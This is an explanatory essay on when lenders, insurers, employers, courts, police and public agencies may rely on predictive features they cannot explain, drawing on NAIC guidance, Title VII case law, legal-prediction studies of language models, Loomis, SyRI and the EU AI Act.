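An American lender that refuses a loan because of a strange feature only has to name the feature. An American insurer that wants to set prices with the same feature may also have to tell a regulator why the feature predicts losses. Employers rarely have to explain anything unless their hiring method excludes one protected group more than another, and even then lawyers disagree about how much employers must explain.

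### The rational explanation

Each American state regulates its own insurance market, and state laws typically forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Officials increasingly have to review a statistical model to check a rate, but many state insurance departments have no actuaries. They can ask for help from the staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate.

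The NAIC's Model Review Manual (2025) reproduces guidance that the commissioners adopted in 2021. The guidance defines a rational explanation as "a plausible narrative" that connects a variable with real-world circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk of loss. A consumer or other educated layperson must be able to understand the explanation easily. It should create enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but the insurer doesn't have to prove causation.

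The NAIC gives two reasons for wanting such explanations. A regulator who has approved a variable may have to defend it to a consumer, a legislator or the media. An explanation can also make the regulator more confident that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or limited to the insurer's own data. An explanation can serve the first purpose without serving the second, because a false one may satisfy a legislator but gives no assurance that the correlation will last.

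Reviewers can ask the insurer to explain why an increase in each variable should raise or lower losses, and the model's results should match the direction the explanation implies. The NAIC tells reviewers to watch especially for unfamiliar variables. If the insurer has no rational explanation for a variable, "greater scrutiny may be appropriate", but the variable does not automatically fail.

The NAIC's staff leave states to decide whether to accept a model or any variable in it, and make no recommendation either way. They also don't test whether variables correlate with race or other protected characteristics. Their reports go only to regulators, although an insurer's own filing may become public under state law.

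### Experience, email and wind

Suppose a car insurer wants to add two variables to its pricing model, years of driving experience and email domain. The model multiplies a base price by a factor for each variable. New drivers get a factor of 1.40 and Hotmail users get 1.07. The Hotmail factor is about the ratio between Admiral's two quotes.

An insurer can easily explain why driving experience predicts accidents. New drivers have had less practice at noticing hazards and handling wet roads, so they should have more accidents, and the factor predicts that they will.

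The email domain probably fails. If the insurer reports that Hotmail users make more claims, it has only restated the correlation. Pointing out that Hotmail users differ in age from other drivers doesn't help if age is already in the model, because the 1.07 is what remains after adjusting for age. Age could still explain it if the model handled age badly, but then the insurer should improve that adjustment and drop the email domain. The insurer might also suggest that people who keep an old email account put off other things, such as replacing their brakes. A layperson could follow that explanation, but without evidence it should give a regulator little confidence.

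The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage to homes, and says only that the insurer should support and explain this. Perhaps neighbourhoods with more crime also have older roofs. If so, the insurer could ask about roofs directly and stop overcharging people with new roofs in high-crime areas. An explanation can be useful even if it leads the insurer to drop the variable.

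An unnamed feature can hardly meet a requirement to explain why it predicts, because nobody can explain why an increase in a feature should raise losses without knowing what the feature measures. Insurers already use a mild version of such features. Principal component analysis, which they often apply to neighbourhood statistics, combines groups of correlated variables into new ones. The NAIC wants reviewers to obtain the names of the variables before and after they are combined, and a step-by-step account of the process. An insurer can supply all of this and still be unable to explain what a weighted combination of forty census figures means.

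### The insurers' objection

NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, attacked a draft of the guidance in March 2020. It argued that rating law requires a variable to predict losses but has never required a causal connection, and that courts have rejected demands for one and judge a rating factor "by its predictive accuracy." NAMIC also argued that it is fair for safer customers to pay less, and that matching price to risk keeps insurers solvent. If a predictive variable is objectionable for some other reason, it said, elected legislators can ban it. NAMIC accused the commissioners of claiming the right to make that political judgment through a document that had not gone through rulemaking.

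The draft had told reviewers to ask for insurers' "basic, causal understanding" of their variables. The adopted text is milder and calls proof of causation "neither practical nor expected". It also states that it doesn't change the legal standards for approving rates, which answers part of the complaint about authority. But extra scrutiny takes time and insurers want to bring products to market quickly, so an insurer may drop a variable it can't explain even where the law would allow its use.

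NAMIC's point about fairness has some force, because when an insurer leaves out an accurate variable, some customers pay for the higher costs of others. Suppose 10 percent of an insurer's customers use Hotmail and cost it $1,070 a year each, while the others cost $1,000. If the insurer ignores this difference and charges everyone the same price to cover its costs, that price is $1,007, so each customer who doesn't use Hotmail pays $7 extra.

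- Price if everyone pays the same: 0.1 × 1,070 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $1,007
- Extra cost to each of the other customers: $7
- Saving for each Hotmail user: $63

Seven dollars is a modest price for a rule customers can understand. Many might pay it willingly, since most of Kiviat's respondents rejected some data they knew was predictive. The amounts would be much larger for driving experience.

Even if accuracy is the only legal test, regulators have a reason to ask why a variable predicts, because they need to know whether it will stay accurate. NAMIC's argument is strongest against the NAIC's other reason for asking, which is to have something to tell the public. A regulator who rejected a variable with lasting accuracy only because it would be awkward to defend would be making the kind of policy choice that NAMIC wants to leave to legislators.

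### What actuaries can establish

In *Correlation vs. Causation*, a presentation for the commissioners' task force, Andrews, Heppen and colleagues (2022) asked why insurers don't simply establish causation and answered, "We Can't!" The four presenters are members of the American Academy of Actuaries but were speaking for themselves. The best method is a randomised trial, in which researchers change one thing for some participants and not for others. To run one, an insurer would have to send randomly chosen drivers onto slippery roads and count the crashes. Pricing models also use many participants and random samples, but they involve no intervention.

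Andrews and colleagues describe a 17-year-old who loses control of a car on a rainy night. Inexperience, rain and darkness all correlate with accidents and may all have contributed to this one, but a statistical model can't show that any of them is a cause. The American actuaries' standard on risk classification therefore requires only that a characteristic be related to the expected outcome.

The presenters seem too pessimistic about establishing causes. They cite asbestos as a direct cause of the cancer mesothelioma, and researchers established that without exposing people to it at random. Several kinds of observational evidence can together make a strong case for a cause. But building that case takes far more work than fitting a pricing model, and an insurer with hundreds of variables can't do it for each one.

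Andrews and colleagues propose rational explanations as a "bridge" between correlation and proof of causation. They suggest that actuaries check these explanations by searching the research literature, testing the correlation on new data, and seeing whether it holds when other variables are added to the model. If old roofs explain why theft predicts wind damage, for example, theft should lose most of its predictive power once the model includes roof age. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Andrews and colleagues leave the criteria for an acceptable explanation to future work by regulators and the industry.

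### Which part of a hiring model must relate to the job?

American employers face no comparable review before they adopt a hiring model. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, allows them to use foolish criteria. They have to justify a neutral-looking criterion only if it has a disparate impact, for instance by excluding far more Black applicants than white ones.

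This doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers much more often than white workers, and the company had not studied whether they were related to job performance. The Court held that any requirement must have "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Congress later wrote a similar test into Title VII. Once applicants show that a particular practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

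Duke Power required a diploma, and applicants could not make up for lacking one. But in a model with a thousand features, a high value on one can offset a low value on another. An employer will want to show only that the final score relates to the job, while a rejected applicant will want the employer to justify every feature.

The law gives each side some support. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), an employer used a written exam that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted 22.9 percent of its Black candidates and 13.5 percent of its white ones. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the employer could not defend the exam by pointing to the overall result. But Title VII lets a court treat a whole selection process as one practice if the applicants show that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

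Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argues that courts should often measure an algorithm's effects as a whole, and should excuse an employer whose final selection is not unequal. A feature that would harm one group by itself may do no harm in combination with others. This can be true even of race. In Kim's example, military service predicts better job performance among Black workers and slightly worse performance among white workers. If most of the records are of white workers, a model that leaves out race will count military service against all veterans, including Black veterans, for whom it predicts better performance.

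A court that measures the effects of the whole model can still consider its features when asking for a justification. It would make sense to concentrate on the features that produce the unequal result. If an employer could remove a feature without changing its model's accuracy or the gap between groups, explaining that feature would matter little to the case.

### The browser and the burden of proof

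The term "job-related" worked reasonably well for exams designed to test a skill. Kim points out that it becomes circular for a model built by searching for correlations with job performance. Such a model is job-related by construction if the term only means that its scores correlate with performance.

A correlation can also be statistically significant and still tiny. Federal guidelines on hiring tests generally treat a test as related to performance if the correlation is significant at the 5 percent level. For a large sample of n workers, the smallest correlation that passes is about 1.96 / √n.

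- With 100 workers: 1.96 / 10 ≈ 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in performance
- With 10,000 workers: 1.96 / 100 ≈ 0.02, which accounts for about 0.04 percent

An employer with enough records could pass this test with a nearly useless model, but would still have to persuade a court that the model was a business necessity.

Kim applies the problem to the finding that people who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. Choosing a browser might make people more dedicated, though Kim considers this unlikely. Some unobserved trait might lead people both to change their browser and to stay in their jobs. Or the correlation might be a coincidence, in which case it could disappear without the employer noticing, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have worked.

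Kim would therefore make employers prove more than a correlation when a model has unequal effects. They would have to show that errors, unrepresentative data or poor choices of variables had not distorted the model. Rejected applicants could hardly prove such distortion themselves, since they would need the training data and the model, which vendors usually treat as trade secrets. Kim would also require the model to be "substantively meaningful". People can debate whether an employer should judge applicants by their browser, but if nobody can identify a feature, they can't debate its use, and Kim thinks the employer should then lose.

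But a good explanation doesn't settle whether an employer should use a feature. The analytics company Evolv found that people who lived close to work stayed in their jobs longer. Long commutes might wear people down, which would explain the pattern. Evolv still left distance out of its hiring algorithm, because where people live is correlated with race in many American cities.

### A police department that hires by favourite song

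*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) proposes a similar rule in the form of an invented court judgment. It is set in the city from the animated film *Zootopia*, where discrimination between carnivores and herbivores counts as race discrimination. The police department removes species from its personnel files and trains a model on everything else to predict officers' performance. A preference for one pop song can raise an applicant's score by 1.8 points. The department starts hiring almost only carnivores, and no one can explain why the model works.

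Four officers represent the data:

| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average. Officers who score 150 have an average performance of (100 + 200) / 2 = 150, and those who score 100 have an average of (50 + 150) / 2 = 100. But the score contains exactly the same information as the officer's diet. With a pass mark of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer. The model may have used songs, addresses and snacks only to work out each officer's diet, which the department had deleted.

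The invented court rules that an employer whose model has a disparate impact must show that the scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. If nobody can tell whether the model detects ability or species, the employer loses, because it has the data and chose the model. The department could defend its use of the song by showing, for example, that fast music motivates officers to exercise and that fitter officers catch more suspects. If motivated officers simply like fast music, the department could measure motivation directly and stop asking about songs.

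The rule applies only to algorithmically derived models that have unequal effects, so an employer could still hire by favourite song if no protected group suffered. It is also only a proposal, which Grimmelmann and Westreich wrote in reply to an earlier article by Barocas and Selbst, who expected existing law to let the department win. They do cite a precedent from lending. In 1997 a federal bank regulator announced that it would accept a credit-scoring variable as a business necessity if it was statistically related to repayment and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

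Grimmelmann and Westreich prefer a causal explanation but do not strictly require one, which may leave room for a statistical defence. Suppose a better model scored Amy at 80, Charles at 120, Bert at 130 and Denise at 170. It would separate strong officers from weak ones within each diet, which a model that detected only diet could not do. An employer could test whether a model does this even if it relies on an unnamed feature. The test wouldn't show that all the remaining gap between herbivores and carnivores reflected ability, so a court might reasonably ask for more.

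### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact doctrine, on which these proposals depend. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler 2026, a different Kim) interprets the opinion to mean that the administration will no longer pursue these claims, but notes that a later administration can overrule it. The opinion also doesn't repeal Title VII or bind the courts, so rejected applicants can still sue.

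Derek Mobley brought one such lawsuit after he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and was turned down for all of them, once in less than an hour. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to join, because Workday's recommendation system was a "unified policy" that applied to all of them. The court did not decide in either ruling whether Workday has to explain its features.

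Kim and Eisler think existing law is better suited to algorithms than to human managers. Applicants can prove unequal effects without understanding a model, by running it on many cases and comparing the results for each group. The employer then has to explain why it needs "these particular features, weighted in this particular way", which will be hard for a company that can't interpret its own model. This requirement is close to Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, but it rests on Kim and Eisler's reading of the statute. Courts may instead accept evidence that the score as a whole predicts performance.

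Kim and Eisler acknowledge that few such cases have succeeded and blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm rejected them, and they see only their own result. They want the law to let testers submit invented applications and to make employers report outcomes by group. Without such measures, a duty to explain will seldom apply if it begins only after someone has proved unequal effects.

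### Keep it or drop it

These rules differ in how they treat a feature that is neither sensible nor absurd. According to Selbst and Barocas, model builders tend to keep a strange feature unless it is plainly wrong, because they use machine learning largely to find patterns that nobody expected. Lawyers, they say, tend to drop it unless someone can explain it. American credit law is close to the model builders' approach, and the NAIC leans slightly towards the lawyers'.

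Each default leads to a different kind of mistake. The insurer's first test left it with 65 features, of which 16 were real and 49 were flukes. Suppose its staff react to them as follows.

| Staff's reaction | Real features | Flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 8 | 15 |
| Strange | 7 | 24 |
| Plainly wrong | 1 | 10 |

- Keep the strange ones: 15 real features and 39 flukes, so 28% are real
- Drop the strange ones: 8 real features and 15 flukes, so 35% are real

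With these invented numbers, an insurer that drops strange features loses almost half of its real ones and barely raises the share of real features among those it keeps, because people can also think of plausible explanations for flukes. Testing on a second sample, which raised that share to 84 percent, works far better than either default, so relying on explanations is a poor way to remove flukes.

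Whether to keep a strange feature matters more when the feature survives repeated testing. It may be a stand-in for race, or a pattern that will fade when circumstances change. But dropping it may mean losing a real signal, as the German furniture shop would have if it had ignored the hour of an order. The features used instead may also be no better, even if their explanations sound more respectable.

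Such stories are easy to produce. If people who install their own browser stay longer in their jobs, an employer can say that they take the initiative. If they had left sooner, the employer could have said that they were restless. When the employer could have explained either result, the explanation gives no reason to believe the one that occurred. An explanation gives more support if the analyst wrote it down before seeing the data, or if it predicts something else that can be checked, as the story about old roofs does.

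No single default suits every decision, because the harm from wrongly keeping a feature or wrongly dropping it varies from case to case. If a hospital's model links skin cancer to a higher risk of dying from pneumonia, wrongly keeping the link may fill a bed unnecessarily, while wrongly dropping it may send home a patient who then dies. The hospital should probably keep the link while researchers investigate. If an insurer drops the email domain from its model, its other customers each pay a few dollars more. An employer that keeps a strange feature may shut a whole group out of work, so Grimmelmann and Westreich have good reason to make the employer explain the feature once its effects are unequal.

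### Records in place of stories

Selbst and Barocas would rather rely on developers' records of how they built a model than on intuition. They think a developer can sometimes justify a model by documenting "due care and thoughtfulness", even if its rules remain strange.

The NAIC already asks insurers for much of this. Reviewers can ask how many variables an insurer considered, why it dropped some of them, and what judgments led to its important choices. The number matters because an insurer that tests more variables will find more that predict only by chance. The NAIC wants the documentation to be complete enough for "a qualified third party to form a sound judgment". It estimates that insurers should already have more than half of the information it lists in their files, so the burden seems bearable, at least for large companies.

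Records could help with unnamed features too, since a developer can document how it tested a pattern it can't describe. A hospital could record that a feature in its scans still predicted accurately on three makes of scanner, and an employer could record that its model separated good workers from bad ones within each racial group. A patient or an applicant still couldn't learn from the record what the feature was.

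Developers also write these records themselves, and a company can carefully document every step in building a discriminatory model. Evolv's analysts could have recorded a flawless statistical study of commuting distance and still produced an algorithm that excluded people from Black neighbourhoods. Documentation is therefore most useful when an outsider has the power to read it and reject the model. State insurance regulators often have that power before a price takes effect, but hiring models usually get this kind of review only through a lawsuit.

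## May courts, police and public agencies rely on features outside legal categories?

A private insurer may generally use any variable that the law doesn't forbid. Judges and officials have less freedom, because the law often specifies which facts count. A judge who settled a contract dispute by looking at the parties' email domains would act wrongly, even if the domains usually indicated who should win.

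### Elements, factors and precedents

Lawyers divide a legal claim into elements, and the claimant must prove each one. In a typical trade secret case, a company that sues a rival must show that it had a secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the rival obtained or used it improperly.

Words such as "reasonable" and "improperly" leave room for argument, so lawyers compare the facts with those of earlier cases, called precedents. Researchers have tried to list the facts that matter in these comparisons. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses a list of 26 factors for trade secret disputes from a program called CATO. Each factor favours one side, so security measures favour the company, for example, and revealing the information in negotiations favours the rival.

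Suppose a company locked its formula away but revealed it to a rival during negotiations. The company cites an earlier case with the same two facts, in which the owner of the secret won. The rival replies that the earlier owner, unlike this company, had also obtained a nondisclosure agreement, which is another factor on the list. The judge must then decide whether the difference matters. Both sides can name every fact in this argument and dispute its relevance.

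A model trained only on case texts and outcomes can base its predictions on anything in the text that separates winners from losers, even if it has no bearing on the legal argument. Zhang and Ashley tested whether three small language models internally represent legal factors. They generated short passages that each expressed a known factor, then trained a simple classifier to detect the factor from the model's internal activity. The classifier had an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did almost as well, so the models' internal activity may reflect the wording rather than the legal idea.

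CATO distinguishes information that a rival could have learned by taking a product apart from information that the rival did learn that way. For the smallest model, Zhang and Ashley list the same feature number as the best single indicator of both. Even if a model detects the right factor, it may not use that factor to predict who will win.

### Predicting rulings from the wrong cues

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated people's rights. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict the court's rulings from the facts section of about 11,000 cases. One of them, an expert on the court, looked for cues that predicted the outcome but were legally irrelevant.

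Many of the "no violation" cases were complaints the court had rejected on procedural grounds, which court staff write up differently. The facts nearly always open with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, and the paragraph numbers are lower because no separate section on procedure comes first. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, the networks' prediction flipped.

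To find such cues, the researchers trained simple decision trees on the words in the cases, removed the words the trees used, and trained new trees on the rest. The expert then sorted the removed words into legally relevant ones and distractions. The researchers also treated text length and the identity of the accused state as distractions.

They then retrained the network to ignore these cues. One part of the network condenses a case into a set of numbers, and another part predicts the ruling from those numbers. The researchers added further parts that tried to guess each cue from the same numbers. The condensing part trained to minimise

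error on the ruling − Σ λₖ × (error on cue k)

where λₖ sets how strongly to suppress cue k. It therefore had to keep what helped to predict the ruling and hide what helped to guess the cues, while the guessers trained to get better at finding them.

The table shows the results for predicting whether the court found any violation. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives both outcomes equal weight. To measure overlap, the researchers compared the paragraphs the expert had marked relevant with an equal number of the network's most influential paragraphs, and counted how many appeared in both sets.

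| Model | Macro-F1 | Overlap with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28.2% |
| Original network | 81.2 | 29.7% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% |
| Numbers removed and other cues suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% |

The original network predicted well, but the paragraphs it relied on overlapped with the expert's hardly more than they would by chance. When the researchers tested it on cases without paragraph numbers, its score fell to 51.2. A network trained without the numbers predicted just as well as the original, so the original had relied on cues it didn't need. Suppressing those cues improved the overlap only modestly, and the expert hadn't marked about two-thirds of the paragraphs that were still most influential. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison used one expert and a few dozen annotated cases.

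*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in British data. Its models predicted the outcomes of employment tribunal claims from summaries of the published judgments. Judges write the judgments after deciding, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. A language model picked out 200 suspicious three-word phrases from the 5,000 that the best simple model used. A model trained on those 200 phrases alone reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the full model and about 51 for legal experts who saw the same summaries. But a model trained without the 200 phrases reached 61.6.

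The list of giveaway phrases is rough. A law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model only 53 percent of the time, and one listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common claim. The experiment therefore can't show exactly how much the predictions depended on giveaways, but it does show that a program can beat experts at "predicting" rulings partly by reading what judges wrote afterwards, which wouldn't help anyone whose case is still open.

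Asking a model for legal reasons doesn't fix this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write an assessment and a prediction for free-speech cases from the European court. When they gave it an expert's step-by-step method, law students rated the thoroughness of its reasoning at 4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95, but its predictions did not improve. On a tiny sample of 22 cases, its accuracy went from 82 to 77 percent, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77 percent.

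### Do language models follow precedent?

An experimenter can test whether a legally irrelevant fact affects a decision by changing only that fact. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) took such an experiment, which other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges, and repeated it with the language model GPT-4o. The judges had to decide an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The precedent supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which was supposed to make no legal difference.

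The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. In 100 runs, GPT-4o followed precedent to a significant degree but showed no significant response to sympathy. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40 percent of the time. Law students in an earlier study had behaved much like GPT-4o.

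Posner and Saran take GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a sign that it was a worse judge than the professionals. That inference is weak, because inexperienced people can still apply a precedent correctly. Their better argument is that judges sometimes depart from rules to avoid bad outcomes, and that a legal system may need them to. They also admit that remorse might bear on what the defendant intended.

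Other models were less consistent. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4.1 did so at one of two randomness settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it was given summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o was given in full.

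*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which GPT-5 was given a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. It chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had done so 52 percent of the time. The judges seemed to avoid the law that capped the victim's compensation. Some may have been entitled to do so, because one of the two legal tests in the experiment left them some discretion.

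Language models have done worse in criminal sentencing, where there is usually no single correct answer. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed legally irrelevant details, such as the defendant's wealth or the judge's age. On average, these changes altered the sentence a model gave in more than 15 percent of cases. With randomness turned down, 14 of 15 models showed more significant biases than chance would explain, and the models that came closest to the real sentences tended to be more biased. Most of the models tested were small or mid-sized and didn't reason step by step, so current models may do better.

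These biases would be hard to find in a written judgment. In the war crimes experiment, neither the judges nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy in their reasons, though sympathy had influenced the judges. A court that wanted to use such a model would need to test it with altered facts as well as read its opinions.

### Searches, stops and hunches

American police may not stop someone on a hunch. In Terry v. Ohio (1968), the Supreme Court required an officer to point to "specific and articulable facts" that make the suspicion reasonable. To search a home, police normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An experienced officer's hunches may well be accurate, since people also pick up patterns they can't describe, but the officer still has to give reasons.

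Software could make accurate hunches common. In *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, Berman (2020) imagines a model that predicts with 80 percent accuracy which cars carry drugs. She writes that when people rather than machines produced evidence of statistical likelihood, courts consistently found it not individualized enough to meet even the most permissive standards. Their objection resembles the one against convicting a rodeo spectator of not paying because most of the crowd didn't pay.

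*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) argues that probable cause has never been mainly about numbers. Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than a hundred inputs to find homes with illegal weapons and displays only an address. An inference is probable if it is likely to be true, and plausible if it would explain the known facts. He thinks a warrant requires plausibility, so the police must explain why the facts suggest a crime. The judge can then compare their explanation with the best innocent one and check that it is consistent with constitutional values. In his view, requiring an explanation also kept searches reasonably accurate in the past, so nobody had to choose between explanation and accuracy.

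Suppose the detector is 90 percent accurate. This could mean that it classifies 90 percent of all homes correctly, which would be much less impressive than it sounds. If 100 homes in a city of 10,000 contain illegal weapons, and the detector is right about 90 percent of the homes with weapons and 90 percent of those without:

- Homes with weapons that it flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Homes without weapons that it flags: 9,900 × 0.1 = 990
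- Share of flagged homes with weapons: 90 / 1,080 ≈ 8%

Brennan-Marquez means the more demanding claim that most flagged homes contain weapons. If 90 percent of them did, the police would search ten innocent households for every 90 homes where they found weapons. If officers who could explain their suspicions were right only 40 percent of the time, they would have to search 225 homes to find weapons in 90, and the other 135 households would be innocent. Anyone who insists on explanations has to justify searching those 125 additional innocent households.

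One justification is that an average of 90 percent may not apply to the home in question. Perhaps the detector flagged it because someone there buys gun parts, and the police know that the resident makes props for films. A judge who knew the reason would see that the purchases mean little, but if the detector gives only an address, the judge can't combine its result with the other evidence and the resident can't rebut it. The detector might also rely on something the police have no right to hold against anyone, such as membership of a lawful political group.

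In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that a drug-sniffing dog's record in training can be enough to make its alert trustworthy. The dog cannot give its reasons, but everyone knows what it is meant to detect, so it is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The smell of drugs is obviously connected with their presence, and a lawyer can suggest an innocent source for it. Brennan-Marquez would let police cite a software tool similarly, as one fact in an explanation, if people can understand its output.

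*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to Brennan-Marquez, accepts his account of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule on searches. It disputes his wider claim that machines cannot supply the explanations that legal authority requires, and argues that the imaginary detector hides flaws in that claim. Real tools may reveal more than an address. Even without an explanation, the detector's result could help the police decide where to look for ordinary evidence, as an anonymous tip does, but it would not be enough for a warrant by itself.

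### What Loomis allowed

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged the use of the risk program COMPAS at his sentencing, where the judge had mentioned his high risk scores when ruling out probation. He argued that he couldn't test the program's scientific validity because its developer kept the method secret, and that it was wrong to take his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that considering a score "if used properly" does not violate a defendant's right to due process.

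The court set several conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. They may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report that contains the score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overstate the risk that minority offenders pose.

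equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page by the program's developer, stresses that the sentencing judge had cited other factors that supported the scores, so the scores had not been decisive. Chief Justice Roggensack, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

A judge probably could not keep these apart. The score was unnecessary if the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it; otherwise, the judge relied on it at least partly. The warnings have a similar weakness, because they call for caution without specifying how much judges should discount a high score.

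The ruling also gives little support to using features that nobody can name, because the court accepted secret weights on familiar facts. Loomis couldn't see how COMPAS weighted his answers, but according to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state argued that he had the scores and the itemised answers and could challenge any mistakes. A defendant whose score came from a pattern in a voice recording couldn't check it that way.

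### When is an agency's decision arbitrary?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts can overturn a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". This standard is stricter than any that private companies face. An agency that hired by shoelace colour would be breaking the law, even though a private employer might not be.

The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The federal road-safety agency had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement without properly considering an airbags-only rule. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." An agency may not rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem.

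Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies that use machine learning can meet this standard. An agency would explain what it wants the model to predict, why that serves the law's purpose, which data it used, and how it tested the model on new cases. It wouldn't have to explain how each input affects each result. Courts already tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to accept good evidence that a model works.

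Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), compares designing such a model to writing a rule. She agrees that an agency can explain much about an inscrutable tool, including its purpose, data and limits, and that this serves many of the traditional purposes of explanation in rulemaking. But officials who can't see the tool's criteria find it harder to judge whether those criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations. Inscrutability also makes it harder for data scientists to work with subject experts. A doctor at a benefits agency might notice that a written rule overlooks a rare disease, but couldn't find and correct the same omission in a model that nobody can read.

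How far an agency may rely on a model's validation instead of an explanation depends on what the law lets the agency decide. Suppose an environmental agency has 1,000 factories to watch and can inspect 100. If the law lets it choose which ones, and inspections chosen by a model find twice as many violations as those chosen by inspectors, that record is a rational basis for using the model. The inspection then produces evidence that the factory can dispute.

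Disability benefits are different if the law grants them to everyone who is medically unable to work. A model might match 95 percent of past decisions by using the length of the application or the claimant's postcode. That match would show that the model reproduces earlier officials' decisions, but not that it applied the legal test to this claimant. If the model's features have no names, the agency also can't show that it left out factors Congress didn't intend the agency to consider. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore much stronger for deciding whom to inspect than for deciding who meets a legal definition.

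### European limits

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. SyRI could combine government records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, and flag people who seemed worth investigating. Authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

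The court accepted that the state may fight fraud with new technology. But it held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. Nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and the government did not automatically tell people when the system flagged them. The government said that SyRI didn't use self-learning methods, but the court couldn't verify this.

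The judgment mainly concerned secrecy and weak safeguards, so it doesn't rule out all government use of unfamiliar features. A government that used one would still have to make the system open to checks.

The EU's AI Act goes further for crime. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that someone will commit an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The preamble says people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and gives nationality, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that aren't enough on their own. These are all familiar features, and the ban would apply even if a profile was accurate and everyone understood why it worked.

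The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detector that picked out homes from profiles of their residents would probably fall under the ban. If witnesses had already seen someone carry illegal weapons into a building, the police might be able to use software to help assess that evidence.

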